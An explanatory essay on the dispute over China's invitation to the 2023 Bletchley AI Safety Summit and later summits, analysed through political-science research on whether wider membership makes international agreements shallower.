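# Breadth versus depth in AI safety forums that include China

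## How did China's seat become a dispute, and what do breadth and depth mean?

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes it as the first high-level political process between states to focus on advanced AI models and their safety. The summit covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the agenda concerned catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, for example from biological weapons built with an AI model's help or from people losing control of an AI system.

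British ministers invited China to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and many in their own party thought they should not have. Governments have since met in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each time the hosts have had to decide whether to include China. Some people argue that including a rival weakens any agreement until nobody could object to its wording. Others argue that an agreement on catastrophic risk is worth little if the second leading AI power is not part of it.

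*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but this did not happen. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took up the idea in June 2023, his office spoke only of inviting "like-minded" countries, the diplomatic term for states with similar political systems and security interests, here mostly the United States and its allies. That seemed to rule China out, and the first complaints came from people who wanted it included. *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak* (Devlin, 2023) quoted two Conservative committee chairs. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the defence committee, wanted total "buy-in from the start", and Alicia Kearns, who chaired the foreign affairs committee, wanted to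 understand China's capabilities better and seek common standards. By September the government had come round to their view, and the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation. HuffPost UK reported his argument that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding a leading AI nation.

### The case for the invitation

Sunak gave his reasons on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The dangers he listed were chemical and biological weapons that AI makes easier to build, cyber-attacks and, in what he called the most unlikely but extreme cases, humans losing control of AI altogether. He said that AI does not stop at borders, so Britain could not deal with these dangers alone, and that governments needed a shared understanding of the risks before they could work together on them. He concluded that there could be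 "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

Sunak's aims for the summit were modest. He hoped for a first international statement about the nature of the risks. He also proposed a panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and nominated by the participating countries and organisations, to report on the state of the science. Neither would oblige China, or anybody else, to stop doing something. A host can invite a wider group when it wants a shared description of a danger than when it wants a set of duties, and the British government mostly wanted a shared description.

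Other ministers made the same case in terms of national interest. In *China*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about national security, Scully (2023) gave Cleverly's argument almost word for word and said the government had decided that the invitation served the country. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that he did not think there could be "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China", though he was still working out what part China would play.

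A separate argument about timing came from outside government. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on the summit's aims soon after the announcement, and Garfinkel and Heim wrote up its ideas in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks. The OECD and the G7, two groups of mostly rich democracies that did much of the early work on AI rules, would leave China out by default, and the United Nations might be too cumbersome to make progress. Meanwhile, China was writing its own AI rules, and its policy would soon lose its "plasticity". The participants reasoned that a government is more likely to adopt a framework it can see itself as having co-authored, and more likely to reject principles that Western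 states began drafting without it. An invitation to the second or third summit would therefore be worth much less than one to the first.

Garfinkel and Heim were reporting a conversation among a few specialists, so their account of how Beijing would react is informed guesswork. Some evidence supports it. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, called it "ludicrous" that a Chinese delegation should wait on the sidelines for decisions by "like-minded" countries, and complained of a US-led club imposing its own rules. It also blamed American objections for the half-hearted British invitation. An editorial is weaker evidence than a government's refusal to sign something, but the complaint is the one the workshop had predicted. China was also putting forward its own ideas, a sign that any window of opportunity was closing. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted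 that President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October, one day after the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips, and that the initiative explicitly opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

### The case against

Opponents of the invitation had at least two worries, and a host who addresses one may not address the other.

Few people in 2023 argued that China's presence would weaken whatever the summit produced, though this is the worry that matters most for the later argument over breadth and depth. One participant in the GovAI workshop disagreed with the others and thought Chinese participation could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim explained that other states and organisations might be less keen to come, those who came might disagree more, and people might discuss some topics less freely with Chinese officials listening.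 They added that smaller side meetings could make up for part of the loss. Air Street Press' *China has no place at the UK AI Safety Summit*, from a technology investor's newsletter, argued that the democracies had yet to agree among themselves on many of the issues, so they had little to gain from adding a hostile government to the discussion. A text that could be weakened already existed by mid-October, when Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that British officials had sent attendees a draft describing AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

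Most of the public objections were about security. In the week before the summit, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. In the letter, which HuffPost UK quoted at length in *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she said that Beijing regarded AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith thought that engaging with China made Britain look weak. The Labour MP Graham Stringer also objected, accusing China of thirty years of intellectual property theft and telling PoliticsHome, in *Foreign Secretary Defends China Diplomacy Despite Criticism From MPs*, that it should not attend in any capacity. A spying case had added to these concerns in September, when it emerged that police had earlier arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion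 of working for Beijing, which he denied.

The government answered the security worry by saying that safety and technology are separate subjects. Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), the minister for AI, said in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit would deal with safety and "absolutely not" with advances in AI, which Britain would want to share only with its allies. It is hard to know how well the two can be separated in practice, since some knowledge about making models safe is also knowledge about how they work. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, thought the invitation was right but advised British officials to check technical exchanges on safety in case they improved China's AI capabilities.

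Truss's letter contained another objection, about compliance, that belongs under neither heading. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, she wrote. This objection would apply more to a strict text than to a loose one, since a government cannot break a promise that requires nothing of it.

Hawks on China also disagreed with each other about the invitation. In Forrest and Devlin (2023), *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*, Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pressed for a tougher line on Beijing, called it "broadly good news". He accepted the risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but he thought it would be worse to shut China out before the conversation had begun.

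### Who sat in which room

The British government's compromise had been in circulation since the summer. At the end of August Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, told PoliticsHome that his committee would recommend a summit open to all countries, with sub-groups of like-minded countries for national security. In mid-September Stacey and Milmo reported in *Sunak may ban China from half of AI summit amid spying concerns* that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the event. The summit ended up close to Clark's plan, though many press accounts simplified it to "China came for the first day", which is not quite right.

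Nobody disputes what happened on the first day. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the opening session on the same stage as the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The day also had eight roundtables, four on types of risk (misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society) and four on what developers, governments and scientists should do about them. That same day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union.

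The second day had two parallel tracks, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). In one, Sunak convened "a small group of governments, companies and experts". In the other, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her "international counterparts to agree next steps". Sunak's track had two sessions. The first was on international priorities for the next five years. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed its expected guests: the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the United Nations in person, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore by video. The second session, with AI companies, dealt with testing models before release.

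The official list for this testing session does not include China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's conclusions, lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom), the European Union, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral AI.

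Yet Wu was at Bletchley that day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that the Chinese science ministry confirmed this the next day, although Britain had not listed China among the participants and Wu was absent from the handshakes and the group photograph. The ministry would not say why China had not joined the agreement on testing, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials rejected the text or were never able to sign it. Dowden had offered a partial explanation in advance, saying that "there are some sessions where we have like-minded countries working together" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join those. Reuters also raised the possibility that Wu was too junior to stand beside the leaders.

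Accounts conflict over which meeting Wu attended, but Donelan's is more likely. Reuters called it a "top-level ministerial meeting", which sounds like Donelan's track and would suit a vice minister's rank. Hall and Ray, in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), placed Wu in the "closed-door government leaders' meetings", which sounds more like Sunak's. The UK government's summaries of the second day's roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), name the ministers who chaired them but none of the guests. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lends some support to Donelan's track: the hosts in Seoul reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Most headlines went further than what can be said with confidence, which is that China took full part in the first day,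 had a representative in at least one closed meeting on the second, and does not appear among the participants in the session where governments and companies discussed testing.

Sunak told reporters that some people had said not to invite China and others had said there would never be an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong." China had joined the Bletchley Declaration, which described the risks, but not the separate text about testing models. He was therefore right about the second group only if the declaration is the kind of agreement they had in mind.

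### The summits since

The four summits have had different hosts and rather different aims.

- Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023. The United Kingdom was the host. The purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.
- Seoul, 21–22 May 2024. South Korea was the host, with the United Kingdom as co-chair of the leaders' session. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) set out to review progress on the Bletchley commitments and added two further themes, innovation and inclusivity.
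- Paris, 10–11 February 2025. France was the host, with India as co-chair, and called the meeting the AI Action Summit. Its themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.
- New Delhi, February 2026. India was the host and called the meeting the AI Impact Summit, with "people, planet and progress" as its guiding themes.

Only the first has the word "safety" in its name. That complicates comparing them, since a later text may include less about catastrophic risk simply because the host was less interested in it, regardless of who else attended.

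### Breadth and depth

Each summit ends with an outcome text, a declaration or statement that governments endorse. Arguments about China's seat are mostly about the breadth and depth of these texts.

Breadth is how many states take part in an agreement and how far their interests differ, including whether rivals are among them. Depth is how much an agreement makes its members do that they would not have done without it.

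Suppose ten households share a block of flats with thin walls. Nine go to bed at ten, and the tenth is a drummer who practises until one in the morning. A noise agreement is broader the more households join it, and broader still if the drummer joins. If the nine early sleepers agree to silence after ten, their rule is strict but has no depth, because they would have been asleep anyway. If all ten households agree to silence after midnight, the rule is less strict but deeper, because the building gets an hour less drumming every night.

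So a demanding text can be shallow and a lenient one can have some depth. The example favors the broad agreement, though, because the drummer makes all the noise. If several of the nine held loud parties, they might gain more by agreeing on a strict rule among themselves than by accepting midnight to accommodate the drummer. Frontier AI in 2023 looked more like this second building, because the like-minded states had plenty of AI risks of their own to manage. The companies at the testing session included the leading American developers, while Henshall and Gordon (2023) reported in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that the best-known Chinese chatbot, Baidu's ErnieBot, still lagged behind ChatGPT.

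Depth is also hard to measure, since nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise. One example is the creation of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, whatever their current names (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). CSIS counts the launch of the British and American institutes among the tangible results of Bletchley. But Sunak announced the British one in his speech of 26 October, six days before any government endorsed the declaration, and it grew out of a taskforce that Britain had already funded with £100 million. The approaching summit may have hurried the announcement, but the declaration itself can hardly have caused it, so the institute's creation adds nothing to the declaration's depth. People therefore judge depth from indirect signs, such as how specific the wording is and whether governments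 later do what they said, and either can mislead.

Breadth can mean either the number of members in a forum or the presence of a rival among them. Hall and Ray list Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey among the countries that took part at Bletchley. Without any one of the smaller countries, the summit would have been slightly less broad. China's absence would also have lowered the count by only one, but it would have made the summit a different kind of meeting because a rival would have been missing. An agreement between the United States and China alone would have only two members but would include the greatest rivalry in the field.

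A rival brings conflicts of interest that an ordinary extra member does not. Wu's opening remarks at Bletchley included two. Wu defended the open release of AI models, a practice that benefits China and that some people in the West had begun to doubt, and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Henshall and Gordon reported that Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, took the second point as a reference to American chip controls. Leaving out China alone would barely improve a summit text if it is vague because thirty governments had to agree on every line. But if the text is vague because two governments disagree about open models, cutting the guest list from thirty to fifteen would not help unless it removed one of them.

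Vagueness is also easy to confuse with a lack of legal force. A text is vague if it leaves open what its members have to do, and non-binding if they have no legal duty to do it. The block of flats could have a binding but vague lease that requires residents to "show consideration" and fines them if they don't. Or the drummer could shake hands with the neighbours on no drumming after eleven, a precise agreement that no court would enforce. People often call an agreement "weak" when they mean that it is vague, non-binding, or both.

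Neither of the two texts from Bletchley was legally binding. Opinio Juris calls the declaration a "political commitment". In the testing statement, which was agreed at a meeting without China, governments "plan" to collaborate and to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The statement was more specific than the declaration on one point, that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities both before and after their release. China's presence on the first day may have affected the declaration's wording, but it cannot be the reason that neither text was binding, since the like-minded governments made the same choice when they met without China.

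## Does admitting more members make an agreement shallower?

Political scientists and economists were debating breadth and depth decades before the first AI summit, mostly in relation to agreements on fishing, pollution and tariffs. Many of them believe that an agreement can have many members or require a lot of them, but rarely both. They give different reasons for this, however, and whom a host should invite depends on which reason is right.

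### The least enthusiastic party

The best-known version of the argument that wider membership makes agreements shallower is the "law of the least ambitious program", from political scientist Arild Underdal's 1980 book on fisheries management in the North-East Atlantic. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), trace the law to three assumptions. An international decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, governments act on the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses, not those of others. Underdal concluded that if these assumptions hold and the issue isn't tied to another deal, joint action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This result is more commonly called the lowest common denominator, meaning the most demanding wording that the least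 willing participant will accept.

Suppose five states are negotiating a safety rule for AI models, on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 10 (the strictest anyone has thought of). They would accept rules up to 9, 8, 7, 6 and 2, respectively. They want a uniform rule, which is the same for every member, and they work by a consensus rule, which lets any participant block a proposal by objecting. If somebody proposes 6, four states accept it but the fifth blocks it. The strictest rule that all five will accept is 2. If the host leaves out the fifth state, the strictest rule that can pass is 6.

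Inviting the fifth state therefore lowers the rule from 6 to 2, because the rule equals the lowest ceiling among the members. The size of the group doesn't matter. The rule would stay at 2 if the group left out the first state instead of the fifth, or if it invited twenty more states that would all accept a 6.

The number of members matters indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include a state with a low ceiling. If ceilings were scattered evenly at random between 0 and 10, the lowest of *n* ceilings would average 10/(*n* + 1). That is about 1.7 for five states and about 0.3 for the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Nearly all of the decline comes early, and going from 27 countries to 28 lowers the average by only about a hundredth of a point. At that size, one more country matters little unless there is a particular reason to think it is unusually reluctant,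 and people who worry about China's seat think there is such a reason in China's case.

The level of a rule is also different from its depth, as with the drummer and the early sleepers. If the four keener states would have followed a 6 anyway, a rule of 2 that moves the fifth state up from 0 is the deeper of the two. (How much danger each rule would remove is another matter again, since that depends on who is creating the danger.)

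Underdal knew that his law had exceptions. Reluctant governments sometimes give way to arguments, payments or pressure, and in later work he added that only "pivotal" parties, those the others need, hold a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. In the five-state example, the others can publish a 6 without the fifth state, so it can hold them down to a 2 only if they want its signature more than the extra four points.

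Hovi and Sprinz add several exceptions. Some international bodies decide by majority vote. Three of the five states accept a 7, so a majority would pass it, although the other two could then decline to sign. Voting is less common in practice than in the formal rules, however. In a database of environmental regimes, unanimity and consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules that states used in practice. A lone objector may also back down. In the 1980s Britain was the least ambitious member in European talks on pollution from large power plants, where every government had a veto. Britain gave in after the other governments compensated its allies and left it isolated.

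The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when talks fail. Underdal assumed that each state then goes its own way. If an earlier agreement stays in force instead, any state with a veto can preserve it, whether it is strict or lenient. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once the sanctions existed, any permanent member could block their removal. In 1996 and 1997 several European governments, led by Britain, tried to curb the European Court of Justice, but the more ambitious arrangement survived because they had nowhere near the unanimous support they needed.

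The order in which proposals are considered can also change the result. Suppose there are two proposals, one strict and one lenient, and every state prefers either to no agreement. If the lenient one comes up first, the states that want the strict one can safely veto it, because the others will then accept the strict one rather than have no agreement. This would fail in the five-state example, because the fifth state prefers no rule to a rule of 6. A first summit declaration is about as close as international politics gets to the conditions Underdal described, because there is no older text to fall back on and the host wants every signature.

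### Promises that are easy to keep

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, worried about a different kind of reluctant state, one that signs and then cheats. They disagreed with scholars who had noticed that governments mostly keep their treaties, despite hardly any punishment for violations, and had concluded that punishment is unimportant. Downs and his co-authors suspected that governments comply because their treaties require so little of them.

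Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who has cut her orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a richer one, counts about as few wrong notes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, we learn little from counting broken treaties until we know how hard the treaties were to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore defined a treaty's depth much as it is defined here, by how far the treaty changes what governments do.

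Deeper treaties are harder to keep because they make cheating more profitable. In one model, two states with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to equal cuts, and each threatens to suspend the deal if the other cheats. For a cut of 5 per cent, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating. Larger cuts require longer suspensions, and beyond a cut of about 37 per cent even a permanent one would not be enough. How much the two governments value the future changes the exact figures but not the pattern.

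Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. It let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Two American conversions were closer to 36,000 tons, while Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

One possible remedy is to admit only states that will seldom be tempted to cheat. The members lose whatever the excluded states would have contributed, but they can set a stricter rule among themselves and enforce it. The concern is a state that would readily sign a strict agreement and then behave as if it had signed a weak one. Liz Truss made this argument when she wrote that nobody could expect China to abide by what a summit agreed. A host worried about cheating can learn little from how cooperative a government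 is during drafting, since one that plans to cheat has no reason to object to the wording.

Downs and colleagues give the Mediterranean Plan, in which the countries around the Mediterranean agreed to protect it from pollution, as an example of a broad agreement gone wrong. They say the governments reached consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and included no means of enforcing the few targets that remained. By the mid-1990s pollution had risen, people were still hunting dolphins, and fishermen were ignoring a European Union ban on drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres.

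The Mediterranean plan is a vivid example but not a very good test, because nobody knows what a smaller group of Mediterranean countries would have agreed on, or whether they would have kept to it. The European Union, a smaller group with stronger courts, banned long drift nets, and fishermen ignored that as well. The political scientist Peter Haas took a kinder view of the plan in *Do regimes matter?* (1989), crediting it with giving influence to scientists and other experts, who then steered their governments towards new objectives. Perhaps both accounts are right, and a text that required almost nothing when it was adopted still changed whom ministers listened to. On the general question, Downs and colleagues were more careful than many people who cite them. They wrote "We do not know" in answer to their own question of whether states really have to choose between solving a problem aggressively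 and building a wide community.

### The temptation to stay outside

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would be either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", in the words of a column on the economics site VoxEU. He argued that states stay out because they get cleaner air whether or not they sign, so agreements can be limited in this way even if no state has a veto or cheats. Barrett therefore looked for stable treaties, meaning that no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and the members are better off than they would be with no treaty.

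A small example with invented numbers shows why such treaties tend to disappoint. Ten identical states can each take a precaution that gives every one of the ten a benefit of 1 but puts a burden of 2.5 on the state taking it. No state will act alone, because it would lose 1.5 overall. If three states act together, each gets a benefit of 3 for a burden of 2.5, so a treaty among three is worth having. It is also stable, because if one member left, the other two would stop taking the precaution and the state that left would get nothing. But a fourth state already gets 3 without joining, and joining would leave it with only 1.5 (4 minus 2.5), so it stays out. The treaty stops at three members, even though each state would have 7.5 if all ten joined.

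Now suppose the precaution costs 9.5. No group smaller than ten can break even, so all ten states join, and none leaves because the treaty would collapse. Each state gains only 0.5. The treaty therefore has fewer members when states have more to gain from cooperating.

According to a VoxEU column, later scholars relaxed Barrett's simplifying assumptions but did not overturn his basic result. Osmani and Tol, for example, allowed for a second treaty alongside the first, which made a noticeable difference when there were few players but little when there were many. The column suggests that climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters would do better than talks among everyone, even if the smaller group split into two or three competing treaties. Frontier AI looks more like the case with few players, since only a handful of countries have companies that build frontier models.

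In Barrett's account, the states outside an agreement stay out by choice and do rather well. His prediction is therefore not an argument for excluding states, because shutting out one that would have joined gives it the agreement's benefits without the obligations.

### Different rules for different members

The most direct challenge to the idea of a trade-off between breadth and depth is the political scientist Michael Gilligan's 2004 paper, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* Gilligan argues that the trade-off follows from an assumption people rarely notice they are making, that every member has to follow the same rule.

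In the five-state example, the fifth state dislikes strict rules for itself but has no reason to dislike them for the other four, whose precautions protect it too. So the five could sign an agreement with differentiated commitments, which are stricter for some members than for others. Four would promise a 6 and the fifth a 2. The four lose nothing by letting the fifth in, and they gain whatever its 2 adds to what it would have done without the agreement. Real treaties often work this way. The Kyoto Protocol set different emission levels for different countries, and the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did not require the United States, Japan and Canada to emit the same amounts.

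Gilligan also went further and argued that a reluctant member can make the others do more. In his model, each state *i* has a level of pollution *z* that it would choose if left alone. Its welfare depends on its actual level *x* and on everybody else's:

U_i = −(x_i − z_i)² − Σ x_j², summed over all the other states *j*.

A state thus suffers when it has to move away from its preferred level. It also suffers from other states' pollution, and this harm grows faster than the pollution does. One state, picked at random, proposes a list of members and a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, the talks go to another round, possibly with a different proposer. Once all accept, the members enforce the treaty by threatening to return to their old levels for a while if any of them cheats. The proposer does best by demanding as much of each state as it can without making that state refuse or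 cheat.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 without a treaty and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6.

| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the proposer) | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| State 5 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Leaving out the dirtiest state raises total pollution by more than half. Part of the increase comes from the fifth state, which carries on at 2. But the second, third and fourth states also pollute three times as much as they would if it had joined. A cut from 2 to 1.34 by the worst polluter is worth a lot to them, and the proposer can ask for deeper cuts from them in return. (The proposer keeps a little of the gain for itself, which is why its own pollution is slightly higher in the larger treaty.)

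Gilligan thought the older theorists' logic was sound. When he put a uniform rule into his own model, the single limit became a weighted average of what all the members wanted, and he could easily construct cases in which no uniform treaty could include everybody. In those cases, a treaty was possible only if it left out the most reluctant states. He thought this described European monetary union quite well, since countries with one currency must have one money supply, and the union's founders set conditions that might have kept out countries that preferred higher inflation.

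Gilligan's model has limits, most of which he acknowledges. The largest is that it rules out free-riding by assumption, and free-riding is the temptation that keeps Barrett's treaties small. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state signs, so no state can refuse and still benefit from the others' restraint. In the example, the fifth state would prefer to be left out, since its loss is 0.739 as a member and 0.549 as an outsider. It signs only because its refusal would stop the treaty from taking effect. Gilligan also modelled only benefits that nobody can withhold from outsiders, such as clean air. He expected the result to hold for trade too but did not prove it, and he did not claim that his way of representing the negotiations was general.

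Gilligan's model also assumes that each state has fixed preferences about its own pollution, whatever the others do. This limitation matters more for rivals than for neighbours who share a polluted lake, because what companies and governments in a race will accept may depend on what their competitors do. A state that would accept a 6 if its rival did the same might accept only a 3 if the rival commits only to a 2, for fear of falling behind. An agreement that sets unequal commitments to keep a reluctant state could therefore lose the keener ones.

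Commitments that differ between governments are hard to write into a summit declaration, which is usually a single text that every government endorses and so works much like a uniform rule. Governments usually get around this by promising things "depending on their circumstances", as they did in the Bletchley statement on testing. This wording lets the commitments differ, but it leaves each government to decide by how much.

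### What the data show

Researchers who have tested the trade-off on real agreements disagree. The most hopeful results come from environmental treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, collected 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each by 2006. They checked which features of the texts were associated with more or fewer ratifications, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. If depth drives members away, treaties with demanding features should have fewer ratifications.

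| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications, compared with treaties that lack it |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | no significant difference |
| Enforcement | no significant difference |
| A secretariat of its own | 34% fewer |
| A procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Aid available to all members | 79% more |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more |

Bernauer and colleagues took this as moderately good news, since negotiators can apparently add monitoring and enforcement without deterring members, and can attract members with money. But precise targets, in the first row, are the closest measure of depth, and they do seem to reduce membership.

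The other rows need careful interpretation. The researchers recorded each feature only as present or absent, so a monitoring clause that nobody takes seriously counts the same as one with inspectors. They concede that most of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may be "little more than nominal". Aid may also attract fewer members than the very large last figure suggests, because treaties on problems that need the developing world's help are more likely both to include aid and to have many members.

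A bigger difficulty is that the study covers only what happens after negotiations end. If governments had already weakened a text to satisfy everyone, many countries might then ratify it, and the data would not show what had been lost. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter countries, and that a trade-off may well exist at the bargaining stage. For a summit declaration, bargaining is the most important stage because no parliament has to ratify the text.

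In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) looked at behaviour instead of texts and reached a more pessimistic answer. They studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. Both were meant to increase trade, so their depth is the extra trade they caused between members. The researchers estimated this with a gravity model, a standard statistical tool for comparing trade between pairs of countries while holding constant factors such as their size and the distance between them. Their main dataset had 681,086 observations from 1948 to 2012, each covering one country's imports from another in one year.

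The researchers count ten GATT members in its first year, when membership was associated with roughly 20 per cent more imports between members. The effect shrank as countries joined, and it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero at around 60 members, which the GATT reached in about 1964. The WTO started with 98 members and an effect of nearly 50 per cent, which was also indistinguishable from zero by 2005, when it had about 148 members. Smaller regional trade deals, included for comparison, had a much larger average effect than the GATT or the WTO.

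The results were less clear-cut when the researchers switched to a stricter estimator and a sample of over a million observations. The GATT then appeared to have no effect at any size, but the WTO's effect still faded as its membership grew. Membership also rose in most years, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of time. The researchers included separate controls for every country in every year partly for this reason.

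Bearce and colleagues blame the consensus practice. Every new member gained a veto over new rules, and governments that could no longer raise tariffs moved to other kinds of protection that the organisation could not agree to ban. Consensus also weakened enforcement. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that, but any member can still block the appointment of judges to its appeal body. The body needs three judges to hear a case, and by December 2019 it had only one left because the United States had blocked appointments. The United States was a founding member of the GATT, so the member that used its veto to the greatest effect at the WTO was not a newcomer.

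A third study suggests that the trade-off depends on how well the negotiators know each other. Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, examined 234 trade agreements. When a group of countries made its first agreement together, larger groups made shallower ones. This pattern did not appear in follow-up agreements by such groups, or in agreements between an established bloc and an outside country. They attribute this to large groups wanting very different things at first, then learning to work together through the first agreement. A bloc has already settled its internal differences, so its talks with an outsider are more like talks between two countries.

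This is encouraging for a series of summits, which might start vaguely and improve. But groups that got nothing out of their first agreement may never have tried for a second, so the follow-up agreements could look better partly because only the more successful groups signed them.

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they address different questions. Bernauer and colleagues asked whether demanding treaties deter countries from joining, as Barrett would predict. Bearce and colleagues asked what happens to an existing organisation when more members join. An organisation could easily attract many countries even with a demanding treaty, then lose its effect as they join.

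The rest comes from how the researchers measure depth. When the WTO replaced the GATT, it added agreements on services and intellectual property and made its rulings much harder to block. Judged by its texts, the trading system became deeper, but Bearce and colleagues found that its effect on trade then declined as more countries joined. The Montreal Protocol also looks deeper on paper than in its effects. Bernauer and colleagues credit it with every demanding feature (specific targets, monitoring and enforcement), and it still attracted 164 ratifications. But Downs and colleagues doubted that it had much depth, because most of the cuts in emissions came before governments ratified it. Some economists they cite thought it merely recorded reductions that the polluters were already prepared to make.

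The trade results are a particular problem for Gilligan's argument because he used the GATT as an example of a broad agreement without a trade-off. Its members did not have to set identical tariffs, so it seems to have met his condition for avoiding the trade-off. But he was writing about how the GATT began, and Bearce and colleagues agree that it was unusually deep and unusually broad at the start. The problems came later, as members tried to make new rules and enforce old ones by consensus. Differentiated commitments can allow a reluctant state to join without weakening anyone's commitments, but they do not remove the veto it has as a member.

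### Rivals and numbers

All three studies are about how many countries belong to an agreement, whereas the dispute over China's seat is mostly about one country. There is less research on rivalry itself. *Trade, Political Distance and the ...* (2025) found that GATT and WTO membership is associated with a wider range of products traded between politically distant countries, most strongly in the WTO's early years, from 1995 to 2008. This is some evidence that a broad organisation can change how unfriendly countries deal with each other, at least where both profit.

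In *Geopolitics and Shallow Integration*, Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger (2026) used a formal model to show that it can still be efficient for rivals to bargain over tariffs and leave each other's domestic standards alone, as the GATT did. They had found earlier that rivalry may also be a reason to relax the GATT principle that a member must treat all other members equally. Most proposals for AI safety rules are about domestic standards, however, so a forum that left those alone would have little to agree on.

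Arms control offers better evidence because the number of members stayed the same while the agreements changed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several two-party treaties on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Each time, both had a veto and were each other's main enemy. If rivalry alone made agreements shallow, all of these treaties should have been shallow.

The early nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were shallow, because both governments had more or less agreed to do what they were already planning. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some reductions in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues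 estimate that it still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

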